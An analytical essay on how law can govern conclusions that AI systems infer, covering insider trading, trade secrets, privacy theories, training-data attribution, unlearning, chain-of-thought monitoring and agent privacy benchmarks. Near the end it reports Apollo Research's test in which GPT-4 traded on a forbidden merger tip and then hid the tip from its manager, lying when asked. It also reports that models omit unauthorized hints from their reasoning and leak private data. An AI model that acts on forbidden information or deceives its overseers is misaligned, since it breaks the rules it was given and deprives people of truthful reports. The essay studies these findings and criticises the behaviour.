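Suppose a chatbot infers a restricted detail of a weapon's design from physics textbooks and tells it to a student. This wouldn't break a source rule, since every textbook was public. Under a content rule, officials only have to compare the answer with the secret, without reconstructing the chatbot's reasoning.

The developer can't make that comparison because its staff don't know the secret. Filtering weapons documents out of the training data would not guarantee that the model never infers a secret. If the government gave the developer a precise list of answers to block, it would reveal the secrets. If it gave only a broad list of topics, the chatbot would refuse many harmless questions from physics students. It is also unclear whether the developer would have broken the Atomic Energy Act, because a violation requires reason to believe that the data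 will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company that doesn't know its model has revealed anything could plausibly deny having such a reason.

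## Can anyone show how a model reached a conclusion?

Enforcing a source rule, unlike enforcing a content rule, requires showing where a model's answer came from. Training on each document adjusts many of the same weights, so the effects of all the documents are mixed together. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* notes that models keep no record of which data influenced which output, making it hard to prove that a firm used a secret.

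### Recalling a fact or inferring it

A model recalls a fact if its training data stated it, and infers the fact if it worked it out from data that didn't state it. A model could give the same answer, that the drug trial failed, whether it combined the registry edits with the job postings or trained on a leaked copy of the results.

Finance researchers have studied this problem closely because a model that seems to predict past markets may have memorized what happened. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in past quarters, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for later ones. For the few quarters after its real training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. Hiding names doesn't reliably prevent this either. GPT-4o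 identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter and year, from an earnings call in which the researchers had masked every name, number and date.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tested memory more directly by giving a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% the day after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. For the day of the rise, the model gave a probability of 0.9999 that the price had gone up. For dates after its training cutoff, it almost always answered "unknown". *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found similar memory in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model's answers about how individual shares moved in 2022 had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For dates after its cutoff, the correlation fell to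 0.25, which could be chance.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is not a reliable test for memorization. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorized. Four of the five still did better on the older of these events, because a model legitimately knows more that is relevant to the period just after its training ends.

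They also prove that scores alone can never separate memory from skill. They measure error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model's average error on events before its cutoff is 0.15. Without any memory of those events, its error could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1, and scoring more events doesn't narrow the range. Even a faint memory can make a model look much more skilled than it is. If a model without memory would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, its error would be 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that perfect memory would give.

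Measuring memory therefore requires a comparison from outside the test, such as a similar model whose training ended before any of the events. If the tested model's error rises by 0.06 after its cutoff and the comparison model's error rises by 0.04 on the same events, memory accounts for the remaining 0.02. Zhang and Stadie used comparisons of this kind and found no significant sign of memory in five models that the ordinary check would have flagged. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, found that almost none of those whose tests might overlap with the training data controlled for the overlap.

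### Logs and recall tests

A firm can log every document its system reads while working on a question. For those documents, a log is the best evidence available, as long as the times are exact. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.067% per trade when Wang counted each headline only from the minute it was published and traded at the next opening price. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. A fund whose log records only dates would have the same problem if it had to show that it decided to sell before a tip arrived later that day.

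A log records what the system read but not what difference it made. Wang's trading agents tended to buy the shares with the most positive news, yet in tests with two models they earned just as much without the headlines. A log also leaves out what the model learned in training.

An investigator can test whether a disputed document was in the training data by asking the model to continue it. If the model reproduces several hundred words exactly, it almost certainly trained on a copy, but a failure to do so proves little. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026) describes an experiment in which three leading models reproduced almost nothing from copyrighted books until researchers fine-tuned them to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not part of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make it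 reproduce long passages by unrelated authors.

Recall of a short fact is much weaker evidence than recall of a long passage, because the model could have inferred the fact or read it in a lawful news report. The memory may also be false. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories were the most damaging source of error in models' forecasts.

### Tracing an answer to a document

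Training-data attribution is meant to estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. A leading method, influence functions, uses the finished model to estimate how the answer would change if one document had counted slightly less in training.

Suppose a very simple model learns a single number, the average of ten sales forecasts. Nine of them are 10 and one, from a stolen file, is 20, so the model's answer is 11. The stolen forecast is 9 above that answer. Dividing by the ten forecasts, the method estimates that removing the file would lower the answer by 0.9, to 10.1. The true average without the file is 10. For a larger model, the estimate is

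change in answer ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where n is the number of documents and z is the one to remove. ∇L(z) shows how the model's error on that document depends on each weight, and ∇f shows how the answer does. H describes how sharply the average error over all the documents curves as the weights change, which determines how far the model would move if the document's pull disappeared.

Nobody can calculate H exactly for billions of weights. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that training has fully settled, which is rarely true of large models. And if the training data contains five copies of a stolen memo, removing any one may change almost nothing, so an investigator who tests them separately could conclude that the memo didn't matter. Attribution is therefore more useful for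 finding documents to investigate than for proving a case.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the disputed data. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. Training each one took about 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. In a trading test, models that had seen only earlier data achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the 2024 model, which had seen data from the years it was predicting.

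That measures the value of a whole period of data. Measuring one file's effect on a leading model would cost far more and require several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Even then, if a model retrained without the file reaches the same conclusion, that shows only that the file wasn't necessary for reaching it.

### The model's own account

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning looks like the explanation a court would want. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, they often add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.

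In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. One kind of hint told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the closest these tests come to a stolen file. Claude mentioned hints of that kind 41% of the time and R1 19%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% in similar tests of 12 open-weight models. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers, so a claimant who gets only the answers would miss most of them. Three ways of classifying the same responses also gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

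Newer models do not necessarily reveal more in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and still give the right answer, so part of the computation must have happened outside the text.

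*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior far better than watching only its actions and answers. If a fund's system wrote that the leaked calendar suggested a failed trial, that would be strong evidence against the fund, but a fund shouldn't be able to clear itself by showing that its system's reasoning never mentioned the calendar.

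Changing what the model reads and running it again is usually more informative. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters, it made the error in only one of 30. They also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the effects of such changes. None of the tools improved its predictions.

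### A memo that changes four runs in a hundred

Suppose a fund's system reads forty documents about a company, including a confidential memo that the company's banker leaked, and recommends buying the shares. Compliance staff then rerun the system many times, and it recommends the purchase in 62% of runs with the memo and 58% of runs without it.

The four-point difference could easily be due to chance with 100 runs of each kind, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 runs of each, the margin falls to about 1.4 points and the difference is almost certainly real.

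Under a causation test, a court would ask whether the fund would have bought the shares without the memo. The system recommends buying in 58% of runs without the memo and 62% with it, but those rates alone can't settle the question. If the memo only ever pushes the system toward buying, it made the difference in 4 of every 62 buy recommendations, or 6.5%, and a claimant who had to show that it probably caused this purchase would lose. But the memo might push in both directions. If it turned 42 runs in every 100 from "don't buy" to "buy" and 38 the other way, the rate would also rise from 58% to 62%, and the memo would be responsible for 42 of the 62 buy recommendations, or 68%.

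The result also depends on how the fund turns recommendations into trades. If it runs the system thousands of times and buys only when more than 60% of the runs agree, the memo determines whether it buys. Karvonen and colleagues treat a shift of 15 points or less as no effect, a sensible threshold for explaining a model's behavior. But a fund that considered 10,000 purchases a year with similar memos would make about 400 extra purchases because of the memos.

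Under a possession test, the fund could be liable even if both rates were 58%, as long as the memo was material and the people responsible for the trade knew they had it. This test is much easier for a court to apply, but it can punish a firm for a document that had no effect on the trade. A prosecutor bound by *Kastigar* would be in a worse position than the fund, because even a small real effect would mean the evidence was not wholly independent of the testimony.

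### Clean rooms and unlearning

Software companies have long used clean rooms to avoid disputes about copying. One team studies a competitor's product and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the product builds a new one from the description. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a copyright case about the low-level code inside processors, code that engineers wrote in a clean room still resembled Intel's. That helped persuade the judge that the task itself explained much of the similarity between NEC's code and Intel's.

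A fund could do something similar by giving an isolated model a fixed, dated set of permitted records and keeping the logs. Someone who doesn't know the secret should write the prompt, since the choice of question can reveal it. The model's training data must also exclude the secret, which is harder to ensure. A model trained before the leak avoids this problem but will probably be less capable than newer ones. For confidential files that a firm may lawfully use for some purposes, letting a model look them up is safer than training it on them, because the firm can then disconnect the files and test what changes.

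If a secret is already in the weights, a developer can try unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods by retraining the altered models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy on *other* forgotten facts, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found, also in 2024, that some models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after ordinary compression. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that outputs alone can't show whether a model has forgotten something or learned to conceal it. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, the model might infer the secret again from the rest of what it had learned.

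### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes avoided the tracing problem by making companies delete whole models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photographs, after the agency accused it of misleading people about how it used the photographs. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. The agency didn't have to show how any one photograph or child's record had affected a model.

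These orders give companies a strong reason to check their data before training. But both came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether the remedy was proportionate. Deleting a general-purpose model because of one stolen file among trillions of words of training data would destroy much lawful work. It also wouldn't remove copies that other people had already downloaded, or smaller models trained on its answers.

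### Who should have to prove it?

A claimant in a trade secret case normally has to prove misappropriation, and may fail before seeing any of the defendant's records. *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* (Tishler, 2026) discusses xAI's suit against OpenAI over source code that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. A judge dismissed the trade secret claims in early 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the theft. The court therefore never considered how xAI could show that the code had influenced a model.

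Claimants can sometimes rely on circumstantial evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the self-driving car company WeRide accused a former chief executive of taking its source code to a competitor. The competitor had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. Fast development becomes weaker evidence of copying as AI speeds up honest work. The defendants later lost by default because they had destroyed evidence, including emails, which shows the risk of leaving all the records with the party that may want to hide them.

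A reasonable rule would depend on what records the defendant could have kept. A firm can easily log the documents its system reads while working. If a claimant shows that a forbidden document was available to the system and the firm has no usable log, a court could presume that the system used the document. A firm with good records could rebut the presumption by rerunning the system without the document. The rule has to penalize firms for missing logs, because firms would stop keeping logs that could only hurt them.

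Training data needs a different rule, since no developer can produce a log of how each document affected the weights. A presumption of use would make developers answerable for every secret posted on the web. The claimant should at least have to show that the file was probably in the training data and that the model's output contains something distinctive from it, such as an unusual error. It would then be fair to require the developer, which has the weights and the data, to run the attribution tests and comparisons. But a fund that rents a model from another company has neither, and would have to depend on what its supplier was willing to disclose.

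## What could replace rules about the source?

Because it is so hard to trace a conclusion to its inputs, several scholars propose basing the law on something else, such as whether an inference is reliable or how people use it. Most of their proposals come from privacy law and would help the man with the Tuesday photographs. They don't address the failed drug trial, for which the main alternative is an old idea from securities law.

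### Justifying an inference in advance

Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, or probably will, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, an organization would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are reliable. It would also have to disclose how far it relies on proxies for sensitive traits, and any surprising connections, such as judging creditworthiness from how someone clicks.

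People could then challenge the result. If a company wrongly records that someone owns a home, she should be able to correct the record with evidence. If it predicts that she will default on a loan within five years, she can't disprove that, but she could argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete. The man could similarly object, without handing over his medical records, to the use of holiday-style photographs to diagnose illness. The right would also apply when a human makes the final decision, such as a recruiter who read the diagnosis among other notes.

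Germany had a similar rule for credit scoring, which is no longer in force. From 2010, companies that made such predictions had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, legally obtained data. They could not rely on an address alone, and they had to tell people if they used one. The lender that refuses everyone in District X would have broken this rule, without anyone having to show that the district was a proxy for group A.

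The obvious weakness is that an organization would write its own justification and could reject every challenge. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave the final decision with the organization because they want to preserve its freedom to judge the people it deals with. They answer that a challenge can succeed only if there is a standard to violate, and that data protection law now has almost none for inferences. They also say that organizations should not be the only ones to judge whether an inference is worth the intrusion. That seems essential, because companies will probably treat the requirement as paperwork unless a regulator can reject a bad justification.

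### Regulating by harm and risk

Solove would drop the special categories of sensitive data and protect data in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring it. He considers the categories arbitrary and argues that once the law protects everything from which someone could infer a sensitive trait, most organizations are breaking it. Under his approach, the man's photographs would need little protection on a site where his friends look at them and much more in a system that searches for patients.

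Checking whether religion is on a list is easier than estimating the harm a data set might do, particularly if the harm depends on what a later buyer infers from it. A small company might reasonably prefer a list, even an arbitrary one. But the list no longer gives much certainty in Europe, where an order for non-prescription medicine counts as health data. Regulators could make harm easier to judge by publishing examples of uses they presume to be risky. But if those examples included selling lists of people with particular illnesses, religions or political views, they would soon look like the old categories.

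Solove counts risk as well as harm, so his approach could also cover a diagnosis that nobody has acted on yet. A stored diagnosis can leak, or the fund could sell it.

### A fact that nobody sent

Contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains that the norm for a flow depends on five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor tells the patient's employer the same fact, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow is no longer appropriate.

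The theory seems to have trouble with inference because the man only shared photographs with the public, and nobody sent the fund a diagnosis. Nissenbaum would apply the norm for the inferred fact, not the norm for its inputs. If people accept that Facebook may know a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook doesn't gain permission by inferring it. She compares the inputs to fertilizer, which is harmless on a farm but can be used in a bomb. Making the bomb isn't acceptable just because each ingredient was harmless. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertilizer to register, and Nissenbaum thinks that what data can reveal may similarly justify restricting the data.

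The fund has therefore probably violated the man's privacy, even if it never acts on the diagnosis, because an investor learned about his health without his consent and without owing him a duty of confidence. If his doctor's software had made the same inference, it would be less clear whether his privacy was violated, because his doctor normally learns about his illnesses. He might still object to a doctor reading his social media.

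The theory works best where people already agree on the norms. Nissenbaum concedes that new kinds of data and new companies appear so quickly that it may be impossible to find an established norm to compare them with. Data brokers, for instance, have a marketing category called "rural everlasting" for older, less educated rural people with little money, and no custom governs who may know that someone belongs to it. Raw sensor readings are an even harder case. A manufacturer of smart heating and lighting insisted that privacy could not be designed into its system, because the system recorded only temperature, light and motion, but those readings could show where people were.

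When there is no norm, Nissenbaum would weigh the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. This is a sensible way to assess a new practice, but a company could not easily predict how a court would apply it. Legislators can make the theory more definite by writing rules for one setting at a time. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, which specifies who may receive health information and what they may do with it.

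Nissenbaum was also working with colleagues to add the "origin" of information to the theory, because specifying the type of information might no longer be enough to protect people. So even a leading alternative to source rules may need to account for where information came from.

### Duties for companies that can reconstruct people

Sharma, Kadri and Adler (2026), in *Brokering Safety*, describe a woman they call Ella, whose former boyfriend nearly killed her. She changed her name, city and career, but he kept finding her. She spent hundreds of hours searching online for details about her that data brokers such as Whitepages might list.

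They propose a central registry that a victim of abuse could join with one sworn statement. Brokers would have to compare their records with the registry, using encryption so that neither side sees the other's data. They could not release identifiable information about anyone registered, and would have to keep checking for new details, such as a changed address. They would also have to warn their suppliers and customers. The duty would cover indirect clues, such as the records of a roommate who shares Ella's address.

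California's deletion website for data brokers is a step in this direction, and Connecticut will soon have something similar, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Broker Issue Brief* (2026). The brief warns that such tools can endanger consumers if they are not secure. But California's system leaves out public records such as property deeds, and brokers can wait 45 days between checks. Sharma and colleagues consider that wait far too long for someone in danger.

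*Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (Cofone 2026) argues that the proposal works because it targets inference. Deleting Ella's records leaves her relatives' records and the patterns a broker has learned from other people, which may be enough to find her again. Cofone would therefore put continuing duties on the institutions that can make such inferences. They would have to restrain their systems, let people review and challenge the results, and accept limits on how anyone uses those results. Some of these duties should also cover wrong inferences, because an abuser who gets five possible addresses, one of them correct, has a much easier search than one who gets none.

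A duty that depends on the capacity to infer has no clear limit, since anyone who rents a good AI model has some of that capacity. A broker would also have to work out whom Ella lives with to find her indirect records. Sharma and colleagues reply that brokers already link records in this way to build the profiles they sell, and that a regulator could set thresholds for how close a link must be. This is convincing for brokers, and a regulator could test compliance by trying to buy Ella's address. But the duty would not stop an abuser who uses his own AI agent to search the web, because he needs nothing from a broker.

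### Banning the use and not the knowledge

A legislature could instead let anyone infer the man's illness but forbid insurers to act on it, however they learned of it. This differs from limiting what insurers may ask for. Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite a news report that California, Massachusetts, Michigan and Hawaii bar insurers from asking for customers' credit reports. An insurer there might still estimate a customer's creditworthiness from other data, but a ban on using creditworthiness would cover that estimate too.

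The main objection is cost. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Ten have an illness and will claim $10,000 each on average, and the other 90 will claim $1,000 each. If the insurer must charge everyone the same, it needs $1,900 from each to cover the claims. If 30 healthy customers then leave because the policy is too expensive, the price for the rest rises to about $2,290, and more may leave. Lawmakers can limit this by requiring everyone to buy insurance or by subsidizing it, but then healthy customers or taxpayers pay for the ban. Many people would accept that for health insurance but not for, say, a very large life insurance policy.

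The ban is also easy to evade if an insurer may use any variable except the forbidden one. The Affordable Care Act avoids this for US health insurance that people buy for themselves. Insurers may vary the price only by age, location, family size and tobacco use, so they can't use a model's guess about someone's illness to set the premium. A short list of permitted factors is less flexible than a ban on one trait, but much easier to enforce.

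### Equal access for investors

For the fund's trade on the failed drug trial, the main alternative is close to the rule Justice Blackmun wanted in *Chiarella*. Under his rule, nobody could trade on important confidential information that other investors had no lawful way to get.

Such a rule would settle several of the hard cases. It would cover the intruder who exploits a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and it would cover Panuwat whatever his employer's policy said. It might also cover the bank that trained a model on its clients' old merger files, since no other investor could read them. But the fund could still trade on what it inferred from the registry, the job postings and the shipping records, because anyone can read those.

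A rule based on whether others could have got the same information is still a source rule. It replaces the question of whether someone broke a promise with one that can be just as hard to answer. Satellite images are available to anyone who can pay for them, but the retired schoolteacher can't. The rule would do little for her unless it required affordable access, which would give companies less reason to collect expensive data. It would also need an exception for a company that buys some of its target's shares before announcing a takeover.

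A stricter version could also require equal access to the conclusion, so the fund would have to publish its forecast before trading. That would be fairer to whoever buys shares from the fund, but the fund would then have little reason to make forecasts. In *Dirks*, the Supreme Court wanted to avoid this burden on research.

### Is an inference speech?

In the United States, several of these proposals could conflict with the First Amendment. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Pharmacies sold data companies records of what each doctor prescribed, and the data companies leased reports to drug makers. The drug makers' sales staff used the reports to adjust their pitch to each doctor. Vermont prohibited this use of the records unless the doctor agreed.

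The Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* notes that another appeals court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire as rules about conduct. Vermont's law failed largely because it singled out marketing. The Court was willing to assume that doctors had an interest in confidentiality but, according to Inside Privacy, thought a ban on only one use was not drawn to protect that interest.

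This gives legislators an awkward incentive to write broader laws. A narrow law that bars only advertisers from using inferred illnesses closely resembles Vermont's. A broad confidentiality rule with a few exceptions may be safer, and the Court mentioned HIPAA as an example, but such a rule restricts far more information. The ban on insurers is easier to defend than either because it regulates the price of a policy, not what anyone says. Laws against discrimination in hiring are constitutional for much the same reason.

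Proposals that restrict inference itself are more open to First Amendment challenges. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer argues that the First Amendment should apply whenever the government deliberately interferes with someone's effort to learn something new. That could include both a duty to justify an inference in advance and Cofone's duty of restraint. Bambauer (writing as Jane Yakowitz) has also proposed punishing researchers who re-identify people in anonymized data, which would leave the data available for everyone else's research.

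Sharma and colleagues answer that a broker who sells a file on Ella to one customer is not taking part in public debate, and at least one court has distinguished such files from journalism. They report that since *Sorrell*, lower courts have often kept using the milder test for commercial speech. They limit their registry to abuse victims partly so that it could survive a stricter test, and they think California's law is more vulnerable because it covers everyone. They still have to deal with older Supreme Court decisions that protected news organizations that had published victims' names from public records. Their best answer is a 1989 case in which the Court saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and a computerized summary of them.

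### Inferences that nobody writes down

An inference that nobody knows about is difficult to justify, challenge or restrain. Nissenbaum points out that machine learning can group people by their vulnerabilities without using any concept that describes the group. Wachter and Mittelstadt mention an imagined shopping cart that recommends products based on its contents and how fast someone is pushing it, without ever identifying the customer. Similarly, an insurer using a model might charge more to people who travel every fourth Tuesday, with nothing in its records about a disease.

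A regulator can sometimes find such effects by looking at results. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the Tuesday trips and compare the prices, or ask volunteers who have the disease what they pay. These tests suit Solove's approach and a ban on use, because both depend on what happens to people. They would not detect a fund that infers an illness and keeps the inference to itself.

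Useful research is easier to protect under these alternatives. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require a justification only before large-scale use, so that researchers can first explore data and find out whether an inference is reliable. A ban on use doesn't stop research, so the doctor looking for early signs of the man's disease could study the same pattern that the man's insurer is barred from acting on.

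The table applies each approach to the fund's two conclusions, assuming that it drew both from public records.

| Approach | The drug trial failed | The man has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Source rule | The fund may sell its shares. It might not be allowed to if it had used the leaked calendar. | The fund may keep and use the diagnosis. |
| Content rule | Nobody may trade on the failure until the company announces it. | The fund needs the man's consent or another exception, however it learned of the disease. |
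| Use rule | The fund may know of the failure, but may not trade on it if the law bans that use. | The fund may know of the disease, but an employer may not reject him over it. |
| Right to reasonable inferences | No effect, because the conclusion is about a company. | The fund must justify the inference before drawing it on a large scale. The man can challenge it but can't force a change. |
| Harm and risk | No effect. | The fund's duties grow with the danger to him, and are greatest if it sells the diagnosis. |
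| Contextual integrity | No effect. | The inference is probably a violation, because an investor learned of his illness without his consent. |
| Continuing duties | No effect. | Under Cofone's broad version, the fund must restrain its system even after deleting the diagnosis. The registry for abuse victims doesn't help him. |
| Ban on use by insurers | No effect. | An insurer may not charge him more. The fund may keep the diagnosis. |
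| Equal access for investors | The fund may sell, because others can get the same records. It may not if it used the leaked calendar. | No effect. |

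## What does this mean for overseeing highly capable models?

Organizations that run AI systems already limit what those systems can read, say and do. A limit on reading works like a law that restricts information by its source, so it can't stop a system from inferring the restricted information from sources it is allowed to read. Limits on what a system says or does can stop it from disclosing or acting on what it infers, but they are harder to write and to check.

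### Walls between teams

Banks separate the staff who advise on mergers from the staff who trade, so that confidential news about a deal doesn't reach the traders. This separation is called an ethical wall or information barrier. Manabat (2026), in *Artificial Insider*, warns that an AI system serving a whole firm may leak information between employees who should not share it. One suggested remedy is a separate license for each team or, if that is too cumbersome, for each level of seniority. Licensing by seniority is much weaker, because senior traders would share a system with senior merger bankers.

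A wall between a bank's merger bankers and its traders protects only the files that somebody thought to put behind it. Suppose the traders' AI system can also read the bank's travel bookings, which show six merger bankers flying to the same small town three times in a month. If only one listed company has its headquarters there, the system could infer the deal without opening a deal file, and the access log would show nothing wrong.

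Employees can also bypass the wall by using AI tools that their employer didn't provide. Manabat cites an IBM-sponsored survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI at work, but only 22% relied entirely on tools from their employer.

### Labels that follow the data

An agent that works for several people needs finer controls than an information barrier. Engineers can label each document with its restrictions and apply the same labels to everything the agent writes after reading it. A separate program then checks the labels before the agent sends anything. Rules outside the model don't depend on its judgment, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that recent defenses against prompt injection also use such rules to control what an agent may do with the data it reads.

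However, the labels accumulate as the agent reads. If 1% of a firm's documents are restricted and an agent reads 200 in a day, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of reading at least one restricted document. By evening, the program would probably block most of what the agent writes. The firm can start a new session for each task, but the agent then loses what it learned in earlier sessions.

Labels in effect apply a source rule in software. If the fund's system reads the leaked calendar, its conclusion about the drug trial becomes restricted even if the calendar made no difference. If it reads only the man's photographs and the list of clinics, the diagnosis it infers is labeled "public", and the program lets it through. To stop that, the fund would need to check the content of its messages for diagnoses.

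### Models that decline to guess

Developers also train models to withhold some conclusions. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could listen to speech, separated guesses about a speaker that a voice can't support, such as intelligence or religion, from guesses that it might, such as accent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to make the first kind and to hedge the second. The released model responded as intended in 84% of tests, up from 60% for an earlier version. OpenAI also trained it not to identify people by their voices.

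OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also barred customers from using its services to classify individuals by inferring sensitive attributes, or to infer emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to help a business carry out clearly illegal acts against users, such as privacy violations and illegal discrimination. The man with the Tuesday photographs isn't a user of the fund's system, so he would depend on the constitution's more general instruction to weigh people's privacy against other values.

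Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. Daan Henselmans, a safety researcher at the Aithos Foundation, tested agents in scenarios set in Europe and reports that no leading model complied acceptably with the AI Act and privacy law. The models' scores differed by more than 50 percentage points, which Henselmans takes as a sign that developers have some control over how well their models comply.

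Refusals also affect only what the model says. A hiring agent could refuse to name an applicant's illness and still rank him last because of his Tuesday trips, and a test that counts refusals would record this as a success.

### Do agents respect the setting?

Researchers often test agents against Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In a 2025 test called CIMemories, models wrote messages for imaginary users, with the users' personal details in memory. GPT-5 disclosed 0.1% of the details inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. The figure reached 25.1% when the model did each task five times. AgentDAM, another 2025 test, followed the theory less closely. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that AgentDAM counted any use of sensitive data as a leak, regardless of who received the data.

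Results from 2026 are no more reassuring. *CI-Work* (2026) simulated office tasks and found violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks in applications such as email and calendars. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate. The agent included a background-check record that the manager didn't need.

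Agents leaked information on between 32.5% of tasks (Claude Opus 5, run in Anthropic's Claude Code) and 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These figures overstate the danger in ordinary work, because the researchers worded the tasks to get agents to disclose too much, kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and didn't give the agents the disclosure rules. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks when run in OpenClaw, a different agent program, so the software around a model matters too.

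When Guo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code five times on each task, it leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks. If every run had independently carried the same 32.5% risk of a leak, it would have leaked at least once on 86% of tasks. The leaks must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, which a firm can look for in advance.

The agents protected obvious secrets best. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A system could infer an illness from harmless-looking data such as booking details.

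These results also don't show whether agents protect facts that they infer. A script confirmed that every protected value was present in the files, and the judge had to name the value that leaked. An agent that told the manager to "wait for the lawyers before making an offer" might reveal as much about the background check without repeating anything in it.

Agents may also copy one another. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents that see other agents disclose information become more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable. A firm that tested each of its agents alone would miss this effect.

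### The trading agent and the tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, ran the best-known test of an AI system given information it was forbidden to use. They put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. GPT-4 searched for promising trades but found none, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another employee then told it about a coming merger, adding that trading on the news wasn't allowed.

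GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three quarters of the runs. In about nine tenths of those, it hid the tip when it reported the trade to its manager, and it usually kept hiding the tip when she asked directly. Nobody had told it to trade on the tip or to lie.

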